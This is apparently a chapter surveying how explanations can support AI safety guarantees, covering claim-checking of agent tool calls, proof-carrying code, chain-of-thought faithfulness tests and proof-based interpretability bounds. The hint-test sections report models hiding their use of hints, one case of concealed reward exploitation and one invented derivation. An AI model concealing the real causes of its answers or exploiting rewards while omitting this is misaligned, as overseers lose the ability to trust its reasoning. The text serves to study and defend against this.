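If a model's assessment of its own reasons is unreliable, someone else can assess them. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) proposes that an agent explain its behaviour to a critic, who indicates whether the explanation passes a test. If it fails, the agent offers other explanations, and the critic's responses help correct the agent. A doctor who saw "because it is three o'clock" on the pump's display could reject that reason, and the developers would know what to fix. This improves later behaviour but doesn't by itself prevent a harmful dose.

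In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) add a check before an agent's action is carried out. An agent that acts through software usually sends a tool's name, such as "export records", and a payload containing the details of the request. It may also attach a sentence or two of explanation, which can sound sensible while describing a different action from the one in the payload. Zhu and Wang replace this explanation with a form in which the agent must state what the user wants, which tool it has chosen, which rules allow the action, what the effect will be, how risky the action is, how uncertain the agent is, and whether any untrusted document influenced the decision.

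The server treats the form as a set of claims from an untrusted source. It has its own records of what the user asked for, what each tool does and what the rules allow, and it compares the claims with these and with the payload. For quantities, the rule is

payload ≤ declared ≤ authorised.

Suppose a user authorises an agent to export up to 100 customer records:

| Records in the payload | Records the agent declares | Records the user authorised | Result of this check |
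|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | Passes |
| 5,000 | 50 | 100 | Denied |
| 80 | 50 | 100 | Denied |
| 50 | 5,000 | 100 | Denied |

A plain limit of 100 records would also have stopped the export of 5,000, without a declaration. The declaration makes a difference in the last two rows, where the export is within the user's limit. An agent that declares 50 records and then asks for 80 has made a mistake or come under someone else's influence, and either is a good reason to stop.

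The server can allow an action, send it to a person for review, or deny it. A clear contradiction leads to denial, and uncertainty or missing evidence leads to review. The system's ordinary permissions and its controls on risky effects produce verdicts of their own, and the final decision is the strictest of the three:

decision = max(permissions, claims, effect controls),

where allow < review < deny. The largest of three values is never smaller than any one of them, so a convincing set of claims can never allow an action that the permissions would deny. This is a guarantee as simple as the one for the clamp. It holds however well the agent argues and whether or not its stated reasons are faithful.

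Zhu and Wang tested the design on 136 scenarios, 17 for each of eight kinds of task. In eight scenarios the claims were consistent with the facts, in 96 they contradicted them, and in 32 something was uncertain or missing. They also tried three weaker versions of the check:

| What the server checks | Contradictions it allowed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| The agent has given some reason | 60 |
| The agent has filled in the form correctly | 55 |
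| The main claims match the payload | 35 |
| The claims match the payload and the server's own facts | 0 |

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios and took the expected answers from the same rules that their program implements. It shows that the program works as designed, but not that the design covers what can go wrong in practice. The comparison between the rows is more useful. Requiring only a reason let through most of the contradictions, and even requiring a form that matched the payload let through more than a third, because the form and the payload could be wrong in the same way.

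The results were weaker when language models filled in the forms. Four models hosted by an outside company each described 12 invented actions twice. The server's decision matched the expected one in 71 of 96 attempts. Two models were right every time. Of the 25 failures, 17 came from one model that usually could not produce a readable form, and eight came from another whose service did not respond.

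Telling the models what was wrong did not help overall, since agreement fell to 66 of 96. When Zhu and Wang gave them forms with deliberate errors to repair, they succeeded in 19 of 32 attempts. But the server allowed none of the 64 attempts at actions it should have denied, before or after this feedback. An agent that cannot fill in the form gets less done but gains no extra authority.

It is still unclear how much safety the claims add to ordinary controls. In a test adapted from a public benchmark, 12 proposed actions went against the user's task. The ordinary controls had already held all 12 for review because they were high-risk, so checking the claims only changed the verdict from review to denial. Zhu and Wang never let an action run in their tests. They also disclose a possible competing interest, since both work for Accentrust, the organisation behind the software the check was built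 to work with.

The guarantee depends on every action passing through the server, and on the server having the right facts. The second condition is harder to meet, because users rarely give limits like "at most 100 records". If the request is "send the client what they need", somebody has to turn it into a number, and if another AI does this, its errors become part of the server's facts. The check also covers only what is on the form. If a user authorises an agent to delete one backup, and the agent declares one deletion and carries it out, the numbers match even if that backup was the only good copy.

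This kind of check can work very well when the facts are simple and complete. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained small models to state their tentative choice of action each time it changed during their reasoning. In one test, an agent had to reach a series of objects on a grid while obeying an instruction such as staying at least one square away from lava. A simple program checked each stated move against a set of rules. If the agent's final choice was unsafe, the program used the most recent safe move the agent had stated.

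In a test on a grid, a program that ignored the agent's argument and checked its proposed move recovered a safe move from 80% of the chains of thought that would have ended in an unsafe one. This raised the agent's success rate from 46% to 96%. Language models did badly as checkers in the same test because they struggled to recognise unsafe moves. The program could check moves this way because the rules of the grid were nearly complete, whereas no equivalent set of rules covers every email that an agent might send in an office.

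### When the justification is a proof

A form can be accurate in every field and still leave out the reason an action is harmful. A proof leaves no gap between its reasons and its conclusion, because if every step is valid, the conclusion must be true. A proof is also purely a justification, so it doesn't have to describe how anyone found the answer, and the person checking it doesn't have to know or trust whoever wrote it.

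George Necula, a computer scientist, applied this idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). A computer's owner who wants to run a stranger's program publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own part of the memory. The stranger sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer analyses the program to produce a formula whose truth would guarantee that the program obeys the policy, then checks that the proof establishes that formula. If someone alters the program on the way, the formula changes and the proof will normally fail. If the proof still works, the altered program also obeys the policy.

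The stranger who supplies the program does all the hard work, which is finding the proof. The program also needs no further supervision on the points the proof covers. Necula used the method for packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic, and they ran faster than filters made safe in other ways.

The pump's test record applies only to the software that produced it, a problem proof-carrying code would also solve. If each update came with a proof that no dose exceeds 10 units, a hospital could check the proof and install the update the same day, without waiting for millions of clean doses. Zhu and Wang cite Necula's method as a forerunner of their own, but stress that their forms establish much less, only that the agent's claims agree with the facts the server has looked up.

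Necula's proofs are about programs. A learned model can also supply a proof with each answer, as Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. One of their tasks was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. For 252 and 198, a model might answer 18 and add the numbers 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that

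252 × 4 + 198 × (−5) = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, and so must divide 18. No larger number divides 18, so 18 is the right answer. If the model had answered 36, the checker would have rejected it, because 36 does not divide 198. If it had answered 6, which divides both numbers, it could not have completed the proof, because every sum of this kind is a multiple of 18 and so cannot equal 6.

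The guarantee has the form

for all x, y and π, if the checker accepts (x, y, π), then y is a correct answer to x.

Here x is the question, y is the model's answer and π is the proof. The statement covers every question and every possible model, including one trained to deceive. In some versions the checker asks the model a series of randomly chosen questions instead of reading a fixed proof, so it has a small chance of accepting a wrong answer. Developers can train the model on proofs that the checker accepted, or reward it whenever the checker accepts. This training affects only how often the model succeeds, so a badly trained model will fail to prove many of its answers, but the answers that pass will still be correct.

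Motivated reasoning cannot help a model pass this kind of check. A model can reason its way to the conclusion that a shiv hardly counts as a weapon, but a program that checks the arithmetic will still reject the claim that 36 divides 198. Designers must also decide what the system does when the model provides no proof. A system asked for a divisor can simply give no answer. With the insulin pump, withholding insulin for long enough is also dangerous, so the designers would need a backup controller that is safe without the model.

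Proofs can also make it safe to accept a result that would otherwise be hard to believe. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Many results in computer science assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which states that every method for solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports that an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

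Mathematicians could know that the hypothesis was false without trusting OpenAI's system or knowing how it had found the method. Fortnow adds that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Lean proof had already established the result, but a simpler proof makes it easier to see why it is true.

People still have to read the statement that the computer has checked. A correct Lean proof about 3-SAT would be worthless if the statement defined running time wrongly. In mathematics the statement is usually short and experts agree on what the terms mean, and the doctor's limit on the pump is even shorter. But if a user asks an agent to reply politely to a customer and keep the company out of trouble, nobody can yet write down what the proof would have to prove. A developer could still require a proof that the reply goes only to that customer and contains no one else's account number, but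 would have to judge the politeness some other way.

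## Whether explanations report what the system computes

The arithmetic showing that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is correct no matter how the model found the answer. But most explanations that people offer as safety evidence are useful only if the system worked the way they describe. For example, the display on the three o'clock pump would be useless as evidence that doses follow glucose. Claims that are not about the system's reasons, such as the clamp's 10-unit limit, do not have this problem.

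Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something in the input, the network or the explanation and checking whether the rest changes as it should.

### Heat maps from a scrambled network

Many early explanations of image classifiers were saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds. They first destroyed what a network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and drew the maps again. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

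The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and GradCAM both passed. Guided backpropagation and a hybrid method called Guided GradCAM failed because they produced almost the same map however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network. Such maps are convincing because they outline objects that are in the picture.

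*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task may have confounded these results. When each image contained several objects and the label depended on only one, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the sanity checks. Even if this is right, a map that doesn't depend on the model is no use for debugging it.

The same check would suit explanations of patient records. DeepLIFT, which produced the ranking of factors for ventilator patients, is equivalent in some networks to multiplying each input by its gradient. Adebayo and colleagues found that the input can affect this product more than the gradient does. If the ventilator ranking stayed the same with random weights, the clinicians who approved it would have been judging the data rather than the network. People can also manipulate post-hoc explanations to mislead others.

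### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by planting a hint in the question, because scrambling the model's weights would make it write gibberish. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model switches from B to D, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers look for it in the reasoning. A chain of thought that gives only chemical reasons for D has left out the hint that very probably changed the answer.

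This test is appealing because the researchers know one true cause, having put it there themselves. They rarely know what causes a model's ordinary answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried more explicit hints on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

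Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where using the hints earned a reward. The models came to use the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is the most worrying of the early figures for safety, because people hope that reading a model's reasoning will reveal when it has learned to exploit a faulty reward.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the internal features that contributed to its answer. Some features worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, while others did a more exact calculation. The explanation described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying, and left out the lookup table. The model gave this explanation after the answer, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written beforehand is false. But in another example, they gave the model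 a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written derivation used an intermediate value that it had invented by working backwards from 4.

### Disclosure rates in 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 questions without hints and then with six kinds of hint. They switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases involving the five kinds that consist of added text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it.

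DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its earlier 39%. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have been a later version, and that the judge had a broader idea of what counts as acknowledgement. The last of these matters more than it may seem. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in two other ways. A keyword search gave 74.4%, and a keyword search followed by a panel of three AI judges gave 82.6%. The gap was largest for hints that appealed to authority or to the model's own past answers:

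| What the hint claims | Disclosed, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

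Claude Sonnet 4 was supposed to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, while the keyword search only checked whether the hint was mentioned. A model might write that a professor favours D, say it will solve the problem independently, and then present an argument for D. That would pass the keyword search, but a reader would conclude that the professor had made no difference. The choice of method also changed which models looked best, with Qwen3.5-27B ranking first by keywords and panel but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4. A safety case that cites a disclosure rate therefore has to state what counted as disclosure.

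A safety guarantee based on explanations also has to state which text people will see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the outcome. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer left it out. The reverse happened in 0.5%. A user who reads only the answer therefore gets a much less faithful account than one who can also read the reasoning.

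The rates also limit how safely anyone can assume that a hint had no effect when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Suppose a hint changes 30% of a model's answers, which is within the range Young found, and the reasoning never mentions a hint that had no effect. If the model discloses 89.9% of the hints that did have an effect, about 4% of the answers whose reasoning mentions no hint will still be due to one. At 39.7% disclosure, about 21% will be. None of the 12 models is among the strongest of late 2026, whose disclosure rates could be higher or lower.

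### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful if it identifies all the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they combined, even if it doesn't list every internal operation. They break this down into four conditions, which one of their examples helps explain. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13, and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

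*Causal relevance* requires each step to affect the answer. If the model would still answer 30 after someone replaced "the third side is 13" with its opposite, that step is not causally relevant. *Causal dependence* requires the answer to come only from the stated reasoning. *Completeness* requires the text to include every critical cause. *Soundness* requires the steps to meet the proper standards, such as those of logic.

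Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, yet they also say that one of them, soundness, is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. For safety purposes, it is better to leave soundness out of the definition, because a doctor needs to see a faithful account of a dangerous formula, like the pump's published rule.

They describe three common failures and what a reader can still get from the text in each case:

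| Failure | How it might look with the triangle | Conditions it breaks | What the text is still good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalising a bias | The prompt contains the false sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model answers 32 without mentioning it | Relevance, dependence, completeness | Nothing, because it misleads |
| Silently correcting an error | The model writes that the third side is 16, then adds 13 | Relevance, completeness, soundness | The answer may be right, though the route is wrong |
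| Taking a hidden shortcut | The model has memorised this triangle but writes out the calculation | Completeness | It may be useful after further checks |

A careful reader can catch the silent correction because the steps contradict each other. Researchers can expose a bias by changing the prompt. A hidden shortcut may leave no trace in the text, so researchers need access to the model's internals to find it.

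Barez and colleagues doubt that better training alone will solve this, because many components of a transformer process a problem at the same time, and a single line of prose can describe at most one of the resulting routes to the answer. In one test, a model still answered that √144 is 12 after researchers had deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. It presumably had another route, such as a memorised fact. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for this account comes from small models, and it may not fully apply to larger ones.

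One objection is that people rationalise too, and nobody asks to inspect a surgeon's brain before accepting her explanation. Barez and colleagues reply that others can check a professional's account against documents and licences, that training can lead a model to keep its real objectives out of its text, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be wrong with a person. The second reply seems the strongest, because a surgeon may misremember why she operated, but she has not been through thousands of rounds of training that reward an account for looking good.

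An unfaithful chain of thought can be useful as a justification. If a model diagnoses a disease because the case resembles others in its training data, and then justifies the diagnosis with a textbook argument, a doctor can check that argument. If the argument is sound, it supports this diagnosis, but it gives no reason to expect the model to diagnose the next patient correctly, because the model didn't use the argument to reach its diagnosis.

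### How many researchers rely on it

Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain of thought, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, to find out how often researchers treat reasoning text as a true account. They had GPT-4o sort the papers into five levels based on excerpts. Papers at the lowest level made no claim about interpretability, and those at the second mentioned it only in passing. Papers at the third level, 15.2% of the total, presented reasoning text to people as an explanation but built nothing on it.

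The top two levels made up 21.7% of the papers. In 18.6%, the researchers' method depended on the text being a true account of the computation, for instance when they read the text to diagnose a model's errors. In the other 3.1% (31 papers), they relied on the text for safety or to argue that a system was fit to deploy. The combined share showed no sign of falling over the period.

The share was higher in two areas where mistakes are dangerous, at 14 of 35 papers on medicine and 14 of 37 on autonomous robots. For law and finance it was 3 of 13, a sample too small to mean much. The percentages depend a lot on how the researchers choose and sort the papers. An earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the overall share at about 25% and the share for autonomous systems at 63%.

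The survey shows how many researchers rely on reasoning text being faithful, but nobody tested the 217 systems for this. Still, if the case for deploying a medical model rests on its reasoning text, that case needs evidence that the text reports what that model computes. The hint tests give plenty of reason not to assume this.

### Leaving something out or getting it wrong

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests make chains of thought look less faithful than they are. Any short account of a vast computation has to leave things out, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be accurate but incomplete, yet the test counts it as unfaithful. They don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful. Their evidence comes mainly from three small models, on which the hint test flagged at least 80% of the cases as unfaithful.

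They first applied other tests to the flagged cases. One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the text had affected it. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. Another test altered the model's weights to make it unlearn single reasoning steps. For one of the models, at least half of the cases they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

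They also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. For each question they collected n responses in which the model had switched to the hinted answer, of which c mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of k responses drawn from these would mention it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, the score for one model, gemma-3-4b-it, rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With hints hidden in tags or marked by black squares, extra attempts made little difference to any of the three.

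Zaman and Srivastava's weakest argument is that the rise suggests the models had left the hint out for lack of space. The chance of at least one success in k attempts rises with k whenever a single attempt can succeed. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its responses would have about a 0.9 chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts, while still omitting it from 87% of its responses. Someone overseeing a pump reads the reasoning for the one dose it is about to give, rather than choosing the most complete of 16 versions.

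The third argument is much better. Zaman and Srivastava separated two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(hinted question, old reasoning) − p(old question, old reasoning),

indirect effect = p(old question, new reasoning) − p(old question, old reasoning),

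where the new reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with the old question and the old reasoning. Swapping in the hinted question raises this to 30%, and swapping in the new reasoning raises it to 45%. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect 35. (These figures are invented.)

For the professor hint, the indirect effect in the small models was reliably above zero on every task, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. So the reasoning influenced the answer and was not just added after the answer was settled. The results for larger models were more mixed. When the hint was in tags, Qwen-3-32B's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

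This refutes the claim that a chain of thought that omits the hint must be a justification made up afterwards. In Barez and colleagues' terms, such text can satisfy relevance and dependence while failing completeness, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. But the finding does little to support a safety claim. If three o'clock makes the pump's model write a persuasive case for 4 units, and that case then produces the dose, the text is a real cause of the dose, but the doctor still has no way to learn that the time influenced it. An omission matters only when the safety claim concerns what was left out.

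The evidence is also limited because the AI judge that decided whether a chain of thought mentioned the hint was poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the first set of tests on cases where no words from the hint appeared, and their conclusions held.

### Text that a hard problem requires

Another reply is that when a task is too hard for a model without the text, the text must carry some of the computation. Similarly, a person can multiply 6 by 7 in their head and then make up a story about how they did it, but most people need paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and the working on the paper is part of the calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that prompting a model to think out loud moves more of the relevant computation into natural language. The hint tests, however, use questions that a model can often answer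 without much writing, and a hint makes them easier still.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step contributes. They cut a chain of thought off after every step, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step a that follows the text s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

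where V is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and Q is the chance after it. They called a step consequential if they could be at least 95% sure that it shifted the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

Almost every response to hard competition problems contained at least one consequential step, and fewer responses to easier problems did. This fits the argument that hard tasks make the written reasoning matter. Du and colleagues then showed a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 stories whose authors most readers considered in the wrong. A cue that the author was not in the wrong largely settled the answer before the reasoning began. The model's answer matched the cue 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step, compared with 58% without a cue.

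A step can be necessary and still score zero if the model would have written an equivalent step every time. The 15% figure is therefore a low estimate of how often the model relied on the text.

Even where the text matters, readers have trouble telling which part of it matters. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important. The first said it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second, which came later, said the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance jumped from about 52% to 94% because the model had found a wrong sign.

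Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the consequential steps, which made up about 2% of the total. The best model scored far below the limit set by measurement noise. Models trained for the task did better on responses with wrong answers, where 55–60% of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important were consequential. On responses with correct answers, only 8–16% were. The reasoning came from models much smaller than the leading ones, but a doctor who reviews a pump's reasoning line by line could easily make the same mistake, approving steps that didn't affect the dose and missing the one that set it.

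Text that a model needs in order to reach its answer doesn't have to mean what it appears to mean, either. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed when they were allowed to write meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. The filler apparently gave them room for more computation. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave perfectly coherent answers. The argument from hard tasks shows that the computation has to pass through the text, but not that it does so in readable English.

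Developers may be able to strengthen the connection. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. For each prompt x they sample n pairs of reasoning z and output o, and the reward for pair i is

(1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))].

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an output, and |oᵢ| is the output's length. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other reasoning sampled for the same prompt. A second term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, so it can't easily score well by inventing a private code.

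The training increased the share of consequential reasoning, and faithfulness improved along with it. The reward alone would not ensure faithfulness, since a chain of thought that ends "so the answer is C" predicts the answer C very well even if every reason before it is invented. Hint tests and similar checks are still needed after such training.

### Comparing the text with the network

The most direct check is to look for the stated reasoning inside the network. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tried this with a model that examined computer code for security flaws. They fed the model's reasoning back into it and trained simple classifiers on its internal activity. The classifiers could tell quite accurately whether the reasoning had included a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. This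 is not strong evidence of faithfulness, because classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The network was reading the text at the time, so its activity would naturally reflect what the text said.

They then took the part of the model's activity that the classifier associated with identifying a vulnerability and replaced it with an average value while the model worked. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while five random changes of the same kind each changed it in 5 to 11. The replacement also removed the vulnerability from the model's reasoning in 13 of the 27 cases where it had appeared. So the activity connected with the stated step seems to influence the answer, though the effect on verdicts fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

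Li and colleagues tried seven kinds of internal analysis on models that followed hints from authority, but could not isolate a compact mechanism. They rightly do not conclude that the reasoning was unfaithful, because the cause may be spread across the network in a way their methods miss. They also insist that evidence of faithfulness is not evidence that a monitor can use the text, or vice versa. Even their positive result covers only one internal direction and 59 pieces of code, whereas a guarantee would have to cover code that nobody has tried.

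## Whether an explanation can be turned into a bound over all inputs

An inexact explanation can support a guarantee if someone can prove a limit on its error. Suppose a neural network runs the insulin pump, and researchers explain its doses with the rule glucose/45. For readings from 40 to 400, the rule's largest dose is just under 8.9 units. If the researchers can prove that the network's dose never differs from the rule's by more than 1 unit, the network never gives more than 9.9 units, which is within the doctor's limit of 10.

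In general, if f is the network, g is the explanation, and

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for all x in X,

then no output of f can exceed the highest output of g by more than δ. Rudin objected that an inexact explanation must be wrong for some inputs, but here the proof allows for the errors. The hard part is establishing δ. Testing a sample of inputs cannot do it, because the largest difference may lie elsewhere. A loose δ is also little use. If the researchers can only prove that the difference is at most 2 units, the limit they get is 10.9, even if the real difference is never more than a tenth of a unit.

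### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into proofs on a task small enough to check every input. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, and on average the models got 99.92% of them right.

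The claims they proved have the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b.

This guarantee concerns the failure rate over all inputs. It needs no confidence level, but it does not show that the answer to any particular input is right.

The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the input would multiply the cases by 64, so Gross and colleagues could not use this method for inputs of more than four numbers.

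To find something shorter, they worked out how the models did the task. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each part of the input gets. These models gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1, almost regardless of their order in the input, and then copied the number with the most weight. If the input is 12, 62, 5, 63, then 63 gets about 77% of the weight, 62 gets about 23%, and the others get almost none.

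One of the shorter proofs checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. To cover the input 7, 20, 41, 33, it checks inputs made from 41, 33 and 7, and inputs made from 41, 33 and 20. If the model gets all of those right, it must also get the original right. This is roughly because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of distracting numbers does no more harm than the worst of them would alone. There are only about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and one other number.

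The shortest proofs use the whole explanation. For example, because small numbers get so little weight, a proof can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them.

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
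| Use the whole explanation, combining terms carefully | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the whole explanation, combining terms crudely | 2 million | 34.9% |

Like the interval method, the crude version has the fault of treating one shared value as if it were two. The careful version first moves most of what depends on the shared value into one term, then searches for the worst case.

Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. The 95.3% bound allows for failures on almost 790,000 inputs, when the true figure was about 13,000. However, among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for models that the explanation described more accurately, though with a lot of scatter. A proof can therefore test an explanation's faithfulness without relying on how convincing people find it.

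Researchers have used proofs to compare explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recount how two teams gave incompatible but seemingly valid explanations of networks that had learned the same algebra task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converted a new explanation and the earlier ones into proofs. The new explanation gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs, which is a better reason to prefer it than its elegance.

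These proofs are still an inefficient way to bound average accuracy. Testing 63 random inputs without finding an error would support a failure rate below 4.7% with 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for statistical guarantees. Proof would be worth the effort for failures too rare to find by sampling, but the bounds would have to be far tighter than 95.3%.

### Small errors that add up

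The main obstacle is whatever the explanation leaves out. A trained network never matches a tidy description exactly, and the differences look like noise. A proven bound has to cover the worst way they could combine. Suppose there are 100 unexplained errors, each of either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the size of the total will usually be around 1, but without information about the signs, the proven bound has to be 10.

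Gross and colleagues ran into this when they simplified, one by one, the matrices that together determine a model's attention. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless. They could have avoided this by multiplying the matrices together, but the shorter proof was supposed to save that work. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why the errors don't build up. If so, better explanations alone will not solve the problem.

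The other difficulty was that people had to write a new proof for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to build the proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity at many layers at once as a combination of features. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. If εₗ is the largest possible error in the description after layer l, then

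εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + tₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and tₗ is the new error that arises there. If every layer could double a difference, an error could grow about a thousandfold over ten layers.

The resulting bounds are informative for single multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers but vacuous for a whole model, meaning they rule nothing out. Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same artificial neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to avoid this. In a small model that writes simple stories, this raised the leading feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the description stayed almost as accurate. That should make later proofs tighter, but an informative bound for the whole model is still a long way off.

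In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) propose a research agenda based on renormalisation, a method from physics that shows which small-scale details can be ignored when predicting large-scale behaviour. They hope to develop similar tools that would bound the effect of the details an interpretation discards. They do not claim that neural networks obey the physics exactly.

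### Proving that a stand-in matches the model

When researchers say that a language model has a feature for some idea, they have often found the feature in a second, simpler network. Two common kinds are sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the model's activations at one layer, and transcoders, which imitate the MLP within a layer. Both are designed so that only a few of their many features are active at once, and another language model usually writes a label for each feature. The labels describe the original model only if the simpler network matches it.

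Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested nine stand-ins for five small open-weight models. They reworded sentences without changing the meaning and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In their main example, the most active features for a dangerous request concerned a disease-causing microbe. After a small rewording, the most active features concerned office life, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

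Their measure of overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. If 10 of the 20 stay the same, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. Converted back into features, the results are roughly as follows:

| Model and stand-in | Kept after one word changed, worst layer | Kept after the whole sentence changed, worst layer | Kept after the whole sentence changed, average layer |
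|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 9 of 20 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 15 | 10 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 14 | 9 | 12 |
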